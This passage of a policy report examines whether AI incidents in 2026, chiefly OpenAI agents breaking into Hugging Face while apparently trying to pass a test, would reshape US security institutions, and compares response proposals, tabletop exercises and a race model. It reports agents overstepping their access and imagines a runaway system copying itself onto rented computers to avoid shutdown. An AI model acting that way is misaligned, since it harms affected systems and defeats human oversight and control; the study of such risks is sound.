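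Some of the pressure from industry also came before the break-in. Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing in June. The employees' letter appeared a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, and collecting so many signatures from rival companies probably took longer than that. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had also brought the subject to an enormous audience by the time Trump announced the task force. Companies also had an interest in supporting a voluntary accord because it imposed no binding rules on them.

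The task force's agenda best indicates what the break-in added. Its study of AI risk will cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Mythos and older worries about weapons are enough to explain the first two. The summer's incidents made model control a much more natural subject, along with a system for reporting such incidents. Trump might well have set up a task force in the autumn without the break-in, but it would probably have focused more on hackers and less on what laboratories' own models were doing.

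### A culprit that the government needs

The break-in had much of the suddenness and visibility of a classic trigger. It led to so little change because no foreign enemy was involved, the company at fault was American, and the harm was limited.

Because there was no foreign enemy, attention turned to OpenAI's conduct, which is a matter for courts and regulators. Even Hugging Face, the victim, was forgiving. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no "malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

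The government also depends on the industry it would have to restrain. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). Officials can bomb or sanction an enemy without losing anything they need, but shutting down an American laboratory would deprive them of technology they are trying to adopt and might help China.

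The limited harm made it easier to leave the repairs to OpenAI. The company paused training, added monitoring and brought in outside investigators, and each step weakened the case for a new public body. But the investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation, whereas American investigators do not need an airline's permission to investigate a plane crash. METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and said this had affected some of its drafting decisions.

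### Whether an AI can be the adversary

Jim Mitre of RAND told senators in 2025 that a sufficiently autonomous AI could itself take the place of a foreign enemy, and IST's Steven Kelly argues that AI systems beyond human oversight threaten national security whichever country builds them. The break-in offers some support for this view. For five days Hugging Face knew its attacker only as an autonomous AI agent with no known owner, and it reported the attack to the police as it would have reported a human hacker. The agents also divided up the work, followed leaders and described themselves as a "swarm", which makes them easier to imagine as an enemy than faulty software would be. People may readily accept the idea of an AI as an enemy, since participants in the experiment about a money-making AI blamed the AI more than its user.

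The argument weakens once people know who owns the agents. When OpenAI came forward on 21 July, an attack by an unknown party turned out to be an American company's mistake. A government can threaten a hostile state or negotiate with it, but there was no point in threatening agents that OpenAI could switch off. The agents also appeared to be trying to pass a test, which made it hard to present them as a national enemy.

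An AI that its developer could not switch off would be a much more convincing adversary. The company would still be at fault, but it would also need the government's help, and officials would face an opponent that was still active. Such an event would differ in kind from the incidents of 2026. People ask who was negligent once an unauthorized action is over, but while the system is still running they also have to ask who can stop it, which is a more natural question for security agencies.

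### The same behaviour in a hospital network

Suppose the agents had broken into a company that runs the computer systems of 30 hospitals in four states. In this scenario, they are still trying to pass a test, not to harm patients, but their activity overloads the systems and the hospitals go offline. Staff cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere, and doctors later conclude that the delays killed 40 people. The overload is plausible because the agents' heavy activity had already knocked out one of OpenAI's own internal services on 4 July.

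If events then followed the real timetable, the hospitals would shut the agents out on the third day, but the public would not learn whose agents they were until the eleventh. Until then, people would look for a human attacker. Officials might suspect Iran, as they did after the attacks on water systems, and some politicians would demand retaliation. Then the laboratory would announce that its test had caused the incident. Much of the anger would turn on the company, and some on the officials who had blamed Iran.

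The political response would be far stronger than it was in 2026. Voters can picture a patient in an ambulance more easily than a stolen file, and relatives could testify to Congress. Prosecutors would probably investigate, and Congress might give a federal body authority to inspect or stop laboratories' tests. That would count as a small security reorganization if the authority lasted and covered security. A major new agency seems less likely, because it might take hundreds of deaths to prompt one and this incident would cause far fewer. The danger would also have passed before most people understood it.

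Suppose that the laboratory identifies its agents on the third day but cannot stop them. For two weeks, copies run on rented computers in several countries, and whenever a hospital restores its systems, they fail again. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that failures of this general type could disrupt essential services and describes such risks as "unaddressed". The FBI investigates crimes, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advises hospitals, and the National Security Agency works mainly against foreign targets. Each would handle part of the response, but none is clearly responsible for shutting down a runaway American AI system.

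No publicly known incident has come close to this. If one did, it would be sudden, visible and frightening, with an active opponent. The only feature it would lack is a measurable gap with a rival, which Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September lacked too. It would also show that responsibility was divided among agencies, a problem the reorganizations of 1947 and 2004 were both supposed to fix. Congress would then have a strong reason to put one body in charge, even if investigators found that the AI agents had only been trying to pass a test.

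## Whether plans and advocates are ready

If runaway AI agents were disabling hospitals, Congress would not have time to design a new agency from scratch, so it would probably start from an existing proposal. According to this argument, the government mostly chooses among existing drafts after a shock, so the people who wrote them have a large say in what it builds.

The argument for having plans and advocates ready has three premises: a policy window of the kind Kingdon described may close within weeks, officials under pressure turn to existing plans, and they take a proposal seriously only if someone with standing argues for it. All three held in June 1940, when German troops were about to enter Paris. The engineer Vannevar Bush, who ran a leading research institution in Washington, brought President Franklin Roosevelt a one-page plan for a committee of scientists to work on new weapons.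 Roosevelt approved it in about 15 minutes, and the National Defense Research Committee went on to sponsor work on radar and the atomic bomb.

RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) similarly predicts that, with AI, some ideas that now seem infeasible or unnecessary will look urgent and obvious in hindsight.

### The homeland security agency of January 2001

The Department of Homeland Security is the standard example of a reorganization planned before the shock that triggered it. On 31 January 2001, a bipartisan commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman proposed a cabinet-level National Homeland Security Agency. It would have combined the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) with several other agencies, according to International Information Programs' *Executive Summary of U.S. Commission on National Security Report* (2001). The commission warned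 that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years.

Respected advocates promoted the plan before the attacks. Hart, Rudman and a fellow commissioner, the former congressman Lee Hamilton, presented it at a Senate hearing on 3 April (U.S. Senate, *Homeland Defense*, 2001). A member of the House had already introduced a bill based on it. Congress did not act, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* lists the report among several warnings that Washington ignored.

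Ten days after the attacks of 11 September, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs held a hearing on whether the government was organized to respond to homeland threats. The hearing record, *Responding to Homeland Threats* (2001), reprints the commission's report. That October, the committee's chairman, Joseph Lieberman, introduced a bill to create a new department.

President Bush resisted the idea of a new department until June 2002. He had first set up a White House office under Tom Ridge, which was closer to a rival plan from December 2000 by a panel under Virginia's governor, Jim Gilmore. The department Congress eventually created combined 22 bodies, far more than Hart and Rudman had wanted to merge. The law also left out their redesign of the National Guard, which the Los Angeles Times' *New Anti-Terror Cabinet Agency Urged* had reported as a main part of their plan. The commission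 supplied the outline of the department, but its plan changed a good deal before becoming law.

### The main AI proposals

Several groups have written plans that an AI shock could bring into use. *After Mythos*, which Rosen and Covino wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made ten recommendations while the White House was still deciding how to respond to Anthropic's model. They want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to be the central point for information about AI risks, working with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. An emergency council would assess any incident above a set level of severity, with experts from a reserve corps who already had security clearances. They also want Congress to establish CAISI in law and give it at least $84 million a year.

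President Trump soon ordered measures similar to parts of this playbook. His June memorandum, NSPM-11, called for a reserve of outside experts and for high-security computing centres. The White House may have got these ideas elsewhere, but their quick appearance fits the claim that officials use plans that already exist. The executive order that month, however, gave CAISI no role.

Hersman (2026) proposes an AI threat fusion center in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. The center would pass classified warnings to AI companies, receive their reports of suspicious users and test models in secure facilities. It would prioritize chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which existing channels cover poorly, starting with biological ones. It could not collect foreign intelligence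 or enforce the law, and regulators could not punish companies based on what they told the center. Without these limits, companies would have a reason to withhold information.

Hersman models the proposed body on the National Counterterrorism Center but does not choose a host agency. Bush created that centre by executive order in August 2004, and Congress wrote it into law four months later, so a president can start a body of this type and Congress can later make it permanent. Hersman hoped to use the 120 days that NSPM-11 allowed for partnerships with AI companies. That period ended on 3 October, so the proposal needs another route to adoption unless agencies quietly took it up.

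Under the mandatory incident regime that Ortega proposed in 2025, a government agency would receive notice of an incident within 24 hours. It could also coordinate an emergency response, examine the AI system and order all relevant companies to fix their security, including those that had no incident. Ortega borrowed these powers from the rules for nuclear plants, aviation and dangerous biological research, but did not settle which agency would hold them.

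The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, wants the government to build AI itself. Its January 2025 *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* calls for several parallel state-backed projects to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A general would lead one of them on a military base near Washington. A six-month steering committee, modelled on Vannevar Bush's, would report to the president. SCSP also wants the National Security Council to prepare ways to destroy or disrupt hostile AGI systems. SCSP bases its case on rivalry with China, and the case does not depend on any incident.

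At the other extreme, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development if leaders decide to. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt. Their agenda lists about 400 research questions, many of which need more work before anyone could study them, so the proposal is far from a plan a president could sign.

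### When an incident should count

Gomez and colleagues propose eight tests for a narrower problem, deciding when an incident needs an international response. They applied the tests to ten documented cases and found that five called for international coordination, two for an alert and three for no action. They put a state-backed espionage campaign that used AI straight into the top category, although a similar campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 led to little more than a hearing in Washington.

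The exercise exposed gaps in existing law. Under California's SB 53, the theft of model weights becomes a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, which may happen much later. The framework would immediately escalate stolen weights, help with a weapon of mass destruction, or a developer's loss of control. It also groups incidents with a common cause, so many small harms can add up to a serious one.

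For ongoing harm, such as psychological damage to some chatbot users, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track fraud losses and raise an alarm when they exceed a set limit. A slow series of AI-enabled thefts could then trigger a warning on a specific date. But the researchers chose the ten cases themselves, and there was no agreed list of correct answers, so their results are better evidence of where such rules fail than of how often the framework is right.

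The table compares the proposals by what would set them in motion, what powers they involve and who would hold those powers.

| Proposal | Trigger | Powers | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hersman's fusion center | Mythos, as a warning of biological risks to come | Share classified information with companies and test models | Open |
| Rosen and Covino's playbook | Mythos; a severe incident for the emergency council | Combine risk information and call up cleared experts | Intelligence director's office, with CAISI |
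| SCSP's parallel projects | Rivalry with China | Fund and run AGI projects; prepare attacks on hostile systems | White House and military |
| Ortega's incident regime | Any event that weakens a company's case that its model is safe | Require notice, investigate and order fixes | An unspecified agency |
| Gomez and colleagues' framework | Eight tests, some of which need no harm | None; it only sorts incidents | No single body |
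| Barnett and Scher's Off Switch | A political decision to halt | Monitor and stop frontier development | International |

Most of these plans are less ready than the Hart–Rudman plan was, because that plan named the agencies it would merge. Leaving the host agency undecided avoids an early fight with agencies that might lose powers, but it would postpone that fight until the crisis. The bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal is further along in this respect because it assigns the Energy Department the job of evaluating AI systems.

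A fusion center within the intelligence director's office may have the best-placed potential advocate. Rosen and Covino chose that office, and Hersman's model, the National Counterterrorism Center, is part of it. The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, whose report is due in February 2027. If a serious incident happened around then, Clayton could propose such a center directly to the president. The other plans would first need an official or a committee chairman willing to take them to the president.

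### What officials do in exercises

Tabletop exercises offer some evidence of what choices officials might make. In RAND's "Infinite Potential" series, players spend two hours acting as the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in an AI crisis. RAND's Girven counts 52 runs across nine scenarios.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked for direct government support. Each exercise in the series has ten to 16 players, which implies 60 to 96 people across the six runs.

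The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who expected the first country to reach AGI to gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal process. In a real crisis, that attitude would favour plans that need only the president's signature over plans that need Congress. It would also give unusual influence to anyone who already had a finished draft, because fewer people would have a chance to object to it.

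*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which was run four times with 50 people. In the scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The players did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's existing list of critical sectors. They also wanted a response plan prepared before the crisis and thought the United States had not done the work to produce one.

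Both findings support the ready-proposal argument only modestly. RAND designed the exercises partly to find out which plans players lacked, so their requests for plans are unsurprising. The organizers also gave players courses of action to discuss, which makes it hard to tell what they would have proposed unprompted. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts, who may behave differently from officeholders.

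*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 players responded to a pandemic caused by the accidental escape of an AI-generated virus. The players' top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. Public health officials have wanted this for years, and it would not require a new AI agency.

### A weak event, or the wrong plan

The main objection to the ready-proposal argument is that a good plan cannot make up for a weak event. The Hart–Rudman plan had eminent sponsors, a Senate hearing and a bill, but it stalled for more than seven months because nothing had happened to make it urgent. Ortega's incident regime had been available for more than a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, yet no known federal reporting law followed. A plan may still help a weak event produce a presidential order, as the overlap between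 the playbook and NSPM-11 suggests. But a statute needs hundreds of votes, which better drafting seldom wins without public pressure.

A ready plan may also be designed for an earlier danger. Hersman compares the government's improvised handling of Mythos in June to a "pickup game", but also warns against building permanent rules around Mythos, arguing that cyber threats will not dominate for long. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to restrict access to powerful models could take money and attention away from repairing the weak systems that attackers exploit.

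Ortega's proposal has a gap of this kind. It covers incidents caused by publicly released systems, but nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on an unreleased research model. A law based on the proposal could have been in force that July without covering most of what happened. Ortega notes that the same approach could extend to models that companies use internally, but somebody would have to make that change before the next incident.

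RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes exercises in which European officials faced a similar problem. In the exercises, criminals were using a government-backed model for cyberattacks. The government backing gave officials some control over the developer at first, but that control no longer helped once an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safeguards.

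The Department of Homeland Security shows the harm a mismatch can do. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hart-Rudman Calls for Homeland Defense* reported in 2001 that Hart and Rudman wanted to build their agency around FEMA. After the September 11 attacks, FEMA instead became part of a large department preoccupied with terrorism. When Hurricane Katrina exposed FEMA's weakness in 2005, Congress had to return some of the responsibilities it had lost.

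Planners can reduce this risk by preparing measures that would help whatever the cause. The players in Robot Insurgency looked for such "no-regret" steps because responding correctly to a Chinese attack, for example by mobilizing forces near Taiwan, would conflict with getting China's help against a rogue AI. They settled on protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Existing agencies could do most of this work with more money and clearer orders, so the plans best suited to an unexpected shock may be the least likely to lead to a reorganization.

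## Whether a shock would strengthen safety institutions or speed up military AI

After a shock, governments could turn to plans with opposite purposes. Barnett and Scher want governments to be able to halt frontier AI development, while the Special Competitive Studies Project wants a general to run an AGI project on a military base. Four signs would show which purpose a government had mainly chosen.

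| Sign | Stronger safety institutions | Faster military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains authority | A body whose main job is to prevent accidents and misuse | Armed forces and intelligence agencies that also use the technology |
| Whether rules bind developers | Developers must test, report or stop, and somebody can enforce this | Developers have few duties beyond supplying the government |
| Where money goes | Testing, monitoring and emergency response | Weapons, computing power and faster procurement |
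| How the government treats rivals | As partners against a shared danger | As targets to outrun, spy on or disable |

One shock can both strengthen safety institutions and speed up military development. Sputnik led to a military research agency and a civilian space agency, NASA, within six months of each other, although NASA was not a safety body. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a closer parallel. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct communications link in June 1963 and, with Britain, signed a ban on most nuclear tests that August. But the Soviet Union greatly expanded its missile force during the rest of the decade.

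### Why an AI disaster could increase demand for AI

A backlash against AI is one of the eight criteria for a warning shot. A shock can change institutions without such a backlash, but those institutions are then unlikely to restrain the technology.

A backlash against AI companies is less likely if a foreign state is blamed for the event. A hostile state that used AI to attack the power grid would probably do so during a wider crisis, when few people would care much about how American companies train their models. A politician who proposed limits on those companies could even seem to be helping the enemy.

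Defending against AI-enabled threats also appears to require more AI. When Anthropic disclosed the Chinese hacking campaign in November 2025, it argued that developers should keep building models that could be misused this way because defenders needed the same abilities. After a pandemic that AI had helped to start, officials would probably want AI to speed up vaccine design and to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

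Military successes are even less likely to cause a backlash in the country that achieves them. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%, and voters who see robots replacing soldiers may well want more of them. If AI wrote software that let one drone beat ten others with the same hardware, governments without that software would be alarmed, but many would try to get it.

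The argument is weaker when the remedy has little to do with AI. Many of the water systems that hackers attacked in July 2026 had weak passwords or none, and a utility can fix that without a frontier model. Defenders can also do a lot with existing models, as the members of Project Glasswing did with Mythos, so their needs are a reason to share today's models with them but not necessarily to hurry the next ones. If attacks kept shutting down hospitals despite AI defences, people may eventually stop believing that more AI would solve the problem.

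### Chernobyl and the ozone hole

People who expect a shock to strengthen safety institutions often cite two events of the 1980s. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government kept quiet until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation two days later and Sweden demanded an explanation. Soviet officials gave a full account to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in August. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments from both sides of the Cold War adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries about accidents and one on emergency help. This took about half as long as the creation of NASA.

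Several conditions made this possible. Fallout had reached much of Europe, and its source was clear. Three Mile Island, where the harm stayed inside the United States, had led to no treaty. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, which had technical experts whom both sides trusted and lawyers who could draft a treaty. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years, so the drafters had existing text to work from.

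The ozone case took longer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Chemical companies resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases. The UN's environment programme had already organized negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. Secretary of State George Shultz supported a strong treaty in an administration that generally disliked regulation. Countries have since cut the harmful chemicals by about 98% from 1990 levels.

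The ozone case suggests that governments can agree on such treaties before the cause is completely clear, although a clear cause is often listed as a condition. A well-supported theory and an alarming picture were enough for them to sign while scientists were still debating what had made the hole. The aircraft measurements that largely settled the question came out afterwards. COVID-19 shows how much harder agreement becomes when rivals dispute the cause. Countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

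These precedents support only modest hopes for AI. The Chernobyl treaties did not require anyone to close a reactor, and a convention on the safety of nuclear plants followed only in 1994. The Montreal Protocol did restrict a profitable product, but companies could sell substitutes, and the most capable AI has no comparable substitute. No international AI body has the standing that the IAEA had in 1986. After a serious accident, a plausible first agreement between the United States and China would be to warn each other about runaway systems. The two rivals would then be cooperating on safety, but the agreement would not slow either country's military AI.

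### A race that a bigger disaster does not slow

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a mathematical reason to doubt that even a terrifying accident would slow a race. In the model, two countries compete to deploy AGI first. The country that deploys is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

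Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of a working AGI, and π is the probability that it is safe. S is the share of the value that goes to the follower. D is what a disaster would cost each country, and I is what the leader spends to deploy. The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because a country that waits still suffers if its rival's AGI goes wrong. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's removes it:

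Leader − Follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I

Suppose that AGI is worth 100, has a 50% chance of being safe and costs 10 to deploy, and that the follower gets nothing.

| Cost of a disaster to each country | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | −25 | 40 |
| 200 | −60 | −100 | 40 |

When a disaster would cause a loss of 200, the leader expects to lose 60 and the follower expects to lose 100, so each country prefers to go first even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region". In this example, the region covers any AGI worth between 20 and 70 when a disaster would cause a loss of 50, and between 20 and 220 when the loss would be 200. A nuclear standoff works differently because a country that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

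A warning shot might convince both countries that the harm from a disaster would be 200 instead of 50. This alone would leave the advantage of leading at 40. But the warning shot would speed up the race if a country also thought its own AGI was safer than its rival's. If it gave its own AGI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 30%, the same change would raise the advantage of leading from 50 to 80. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning in AI executives who say they must compete because others would be less careful.

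Tan concludes that a warning shot would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs. One way is to penalize only the leader if its AGI fails. With a disaster loss of 50, a penalty of 100 would turn the leader's 40-point advantage into a 10-point disadvantage. Because nobody could collect the penalty after a global catastrophe, Tan would have developers put up the money before deployment and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Another way is to share the gains from a successful AGI with the country that comes second.

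### How far the model fits

The assumption that the winner takes everything is doubtful on present evidence. In the example, the advantage of leading would fall to zero if the follower received 40% of the value. Chinese models trail American ones by only months, and other American companies had matched Mythos by August. Ding's work on electricity and engineers suggests that a country can gain a lot from a technology it did not invent. A system that automated AI research might give the leader a permanent advantage, but no country has shown that this will happen.

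The assumption that a disaster would hurt all competitors equally is reasonable for human extinction but fits smaller accidents badly. Chernobyl harmed the Soviet Union most, and California sued OpenAI, not its competitors, over the break-in at Hugging Face. When the leader suffers more than the follower, the harm from a disaster no longer cancels out, and greater harm does discourage racing.

The formulas also leave out the possibility that neither country deploys. If mutual restraint is worth zero to each, both would prefer it to losing 60 or 100. In an earlier model by Lisa Abraham and two RAND colleagues, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes a choice before the race begins, whereas the new one describes a race already under way. Much then depends on whether each country can check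 that the other has stopped. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early stages, but thinks a country that saw its rival about to win might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

A warning shot can change beliefs about safety as well as about the size of a disaster. If an accident convinced both countries that AGI had only a 5% chance of being safe, the expected gain from winning in the example would fall from 50 to 5. That is less than the cost of deploying, so each country would rather follow. The effect therefore depends on whose system failed. By the model's logic, an accident in an American laboratory should make Americans less confident in their systems and less eager to deploy, while the same accident in China could make them more eager by increasing the saviour premium.

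### Which way the 2026 measures leaned

Applying the four signs to the American measures of 2026 gives a rough test. Executive Order 14409 is better evidence of what a shock does than NSPM-11, the memorandum on military AI, because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic explains much of the memorandum.

Authority moved toward intelligence agencies. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, a civilian body, test their models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. In June the executive order gave the NSA's director the authority to decide which models count as dangerous. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office addressed reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its results. By late August the NSA wanted access to every AI model, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models,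 top official says* (2026). The intelligence director also leads the Super Intelligence Force, though the Associated Press reported that Trump promised it would consult consumers and religious groups as well as companies.

It is less clear whether the new rules bind developers. The order calls its testing scheme voluntary, and Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system would need either an existing legal power or a new law. Companies can decline to hand over their models, but they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that companies can neither see nor contest the classified benchmark (Breaking Defense, 2026). The government could also use export controls, as it did against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary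 "in name only" and notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely only after the administration approved the release in July.

Open-weight models remained outside the scheme. On the day the White House told developers this, Sean Cairncross, a senior cyber official, was promoting American open models abroad, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The strictest treatment therefore applied to closed models, even though their owners can still withdraw them and nobody can recall open-weight models.

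Funding so far offers little evidence either way. The order relied on existing funds, and NSPM-11 made its plans subject to whatever Congress provides. The memorandum is clearer about rivals. In the text that the White House published, Trump promised "technical overmatch" over adversaries and told the intelligence director to prioritize collecting information on threatening foreign AI. The State Department was to share the findings with allies. The memorandum contained no instruction to seek common safety rules with China.

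In their approach to authority and rivals, the measures favoured military and intelligence work. They also gave the government more control over releases than it had before Mythos, so they did not simply free companies to go faster.

### Critics and supporters

Much of the criticism of NSPM-11 concerns what it removed. The Biden memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny of others and set minimum safeguards. The privacy advocacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum has no such framework to protect people's rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from caution to speed.

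EPIC is right about the text, but the memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on AI in national security systems, and that policy could restore some of the limits. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so the public may never see all the rules that replaced Biden's.

Supporters point to the safeguards in NSPM-11. It requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and directs agencies to fund research toward that goal. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed its attention to testing, technical staff and updated weapons guidance (quoted in Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*).

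Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz take positions between these in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires agencies to deliver speed and safeguards together. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but doubts that people will trust the Trump White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

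These safeguards mainly protect the government as a customer. A commander needs a system that works and follows orders, but such a system could still be dangerous to other people. The requirement also doesn't cover a model that a company is testing for its own purposes, and the Hugging Face break-in began with such a model.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) raises the opposite concern, warning that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. If so, a security-led response might neither make AI safer nor keep the United States ahead.

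### Whether security agencies can enforce safety

The argument that security agencies can do AI safety work is stronger than many safety advocates might expect. They already have staff with clearances, legal powers and access to intelligence about attackers. In June the Commerce Department got two models off the market without waiting for Congress, which no civilian testing body could have done. The companies' reported pause in cryptography research suggests the NSA can influence even unreleased work.

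The executive order may also make stricter rules easier to write later. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that a mandatory system needs a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, and that the order creates one even though it rules out licensing.

But the benchmark covers hacking ability, not whether a model deceives its developers or resists control. A company cannot design a model to meet a standard it doesn't know, and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) claimed in late June that even the administration did not seem to know what would meet its standard. The White House had not published its testing framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which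 models the framework covered. Secrecy can keep dangerous details from attackers, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a decision was made for safety or as a political favour.

Security agencies also want to use the technology they would restrain. The NSA spies on foreign computers, so a model that is good at finding software flaws is both useful and worrying to it. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest from 1954, when it began both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power while also making nuclear weapons. Critics thought it too lenient toward the industry, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate commission. Security agencies could plausibly handle the first weeks of an AI emergency, but a lasting safety system would need an enforcer with less interest in using the technology.

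### What tilts the response

The cases, the model and the experiments on blame suggest five features that affect whether a shock strengthens safety institutions or speeds up military AI. The table is an untested judgment based on this evidence.

| Feature | Favours safety institutions | Favours military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An accident in the country's own laboratory | An attack by a foreign state, or a rival's accident |
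| Who suffers | Both rivals | One country |
| Apparent remedy | Inspecting, reporting or stopping | More AI for defence |
| State of the race | Neither side seems about to win | A rival has just taken the lead |
| Who has a plan ready | A civilian or international body that both sides trust | An intelligence agency or the armed forces |

A public Chinese lead in AI with military uses would favour military AI on almost every row. Runaway American AI agents that disabled hospitals in both the United States and China would favour safety on at least the first three rows. A foreign state's attack on the power grid would favour military AI unless the attackers lost control of their AI system and it spread to other countries.

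The cause probably matters most at the start, because officials act on their first explanation. In the imagined hospital accident, the president might already have moved forces or authorized a cyberattack by the time the laboratory came forward. RAND's Robot Insurgency players worried that they could lose China's help by taking such a step. A government that waited for better evidence could still ask for that help, but it would be under heavy pressure not to wait.
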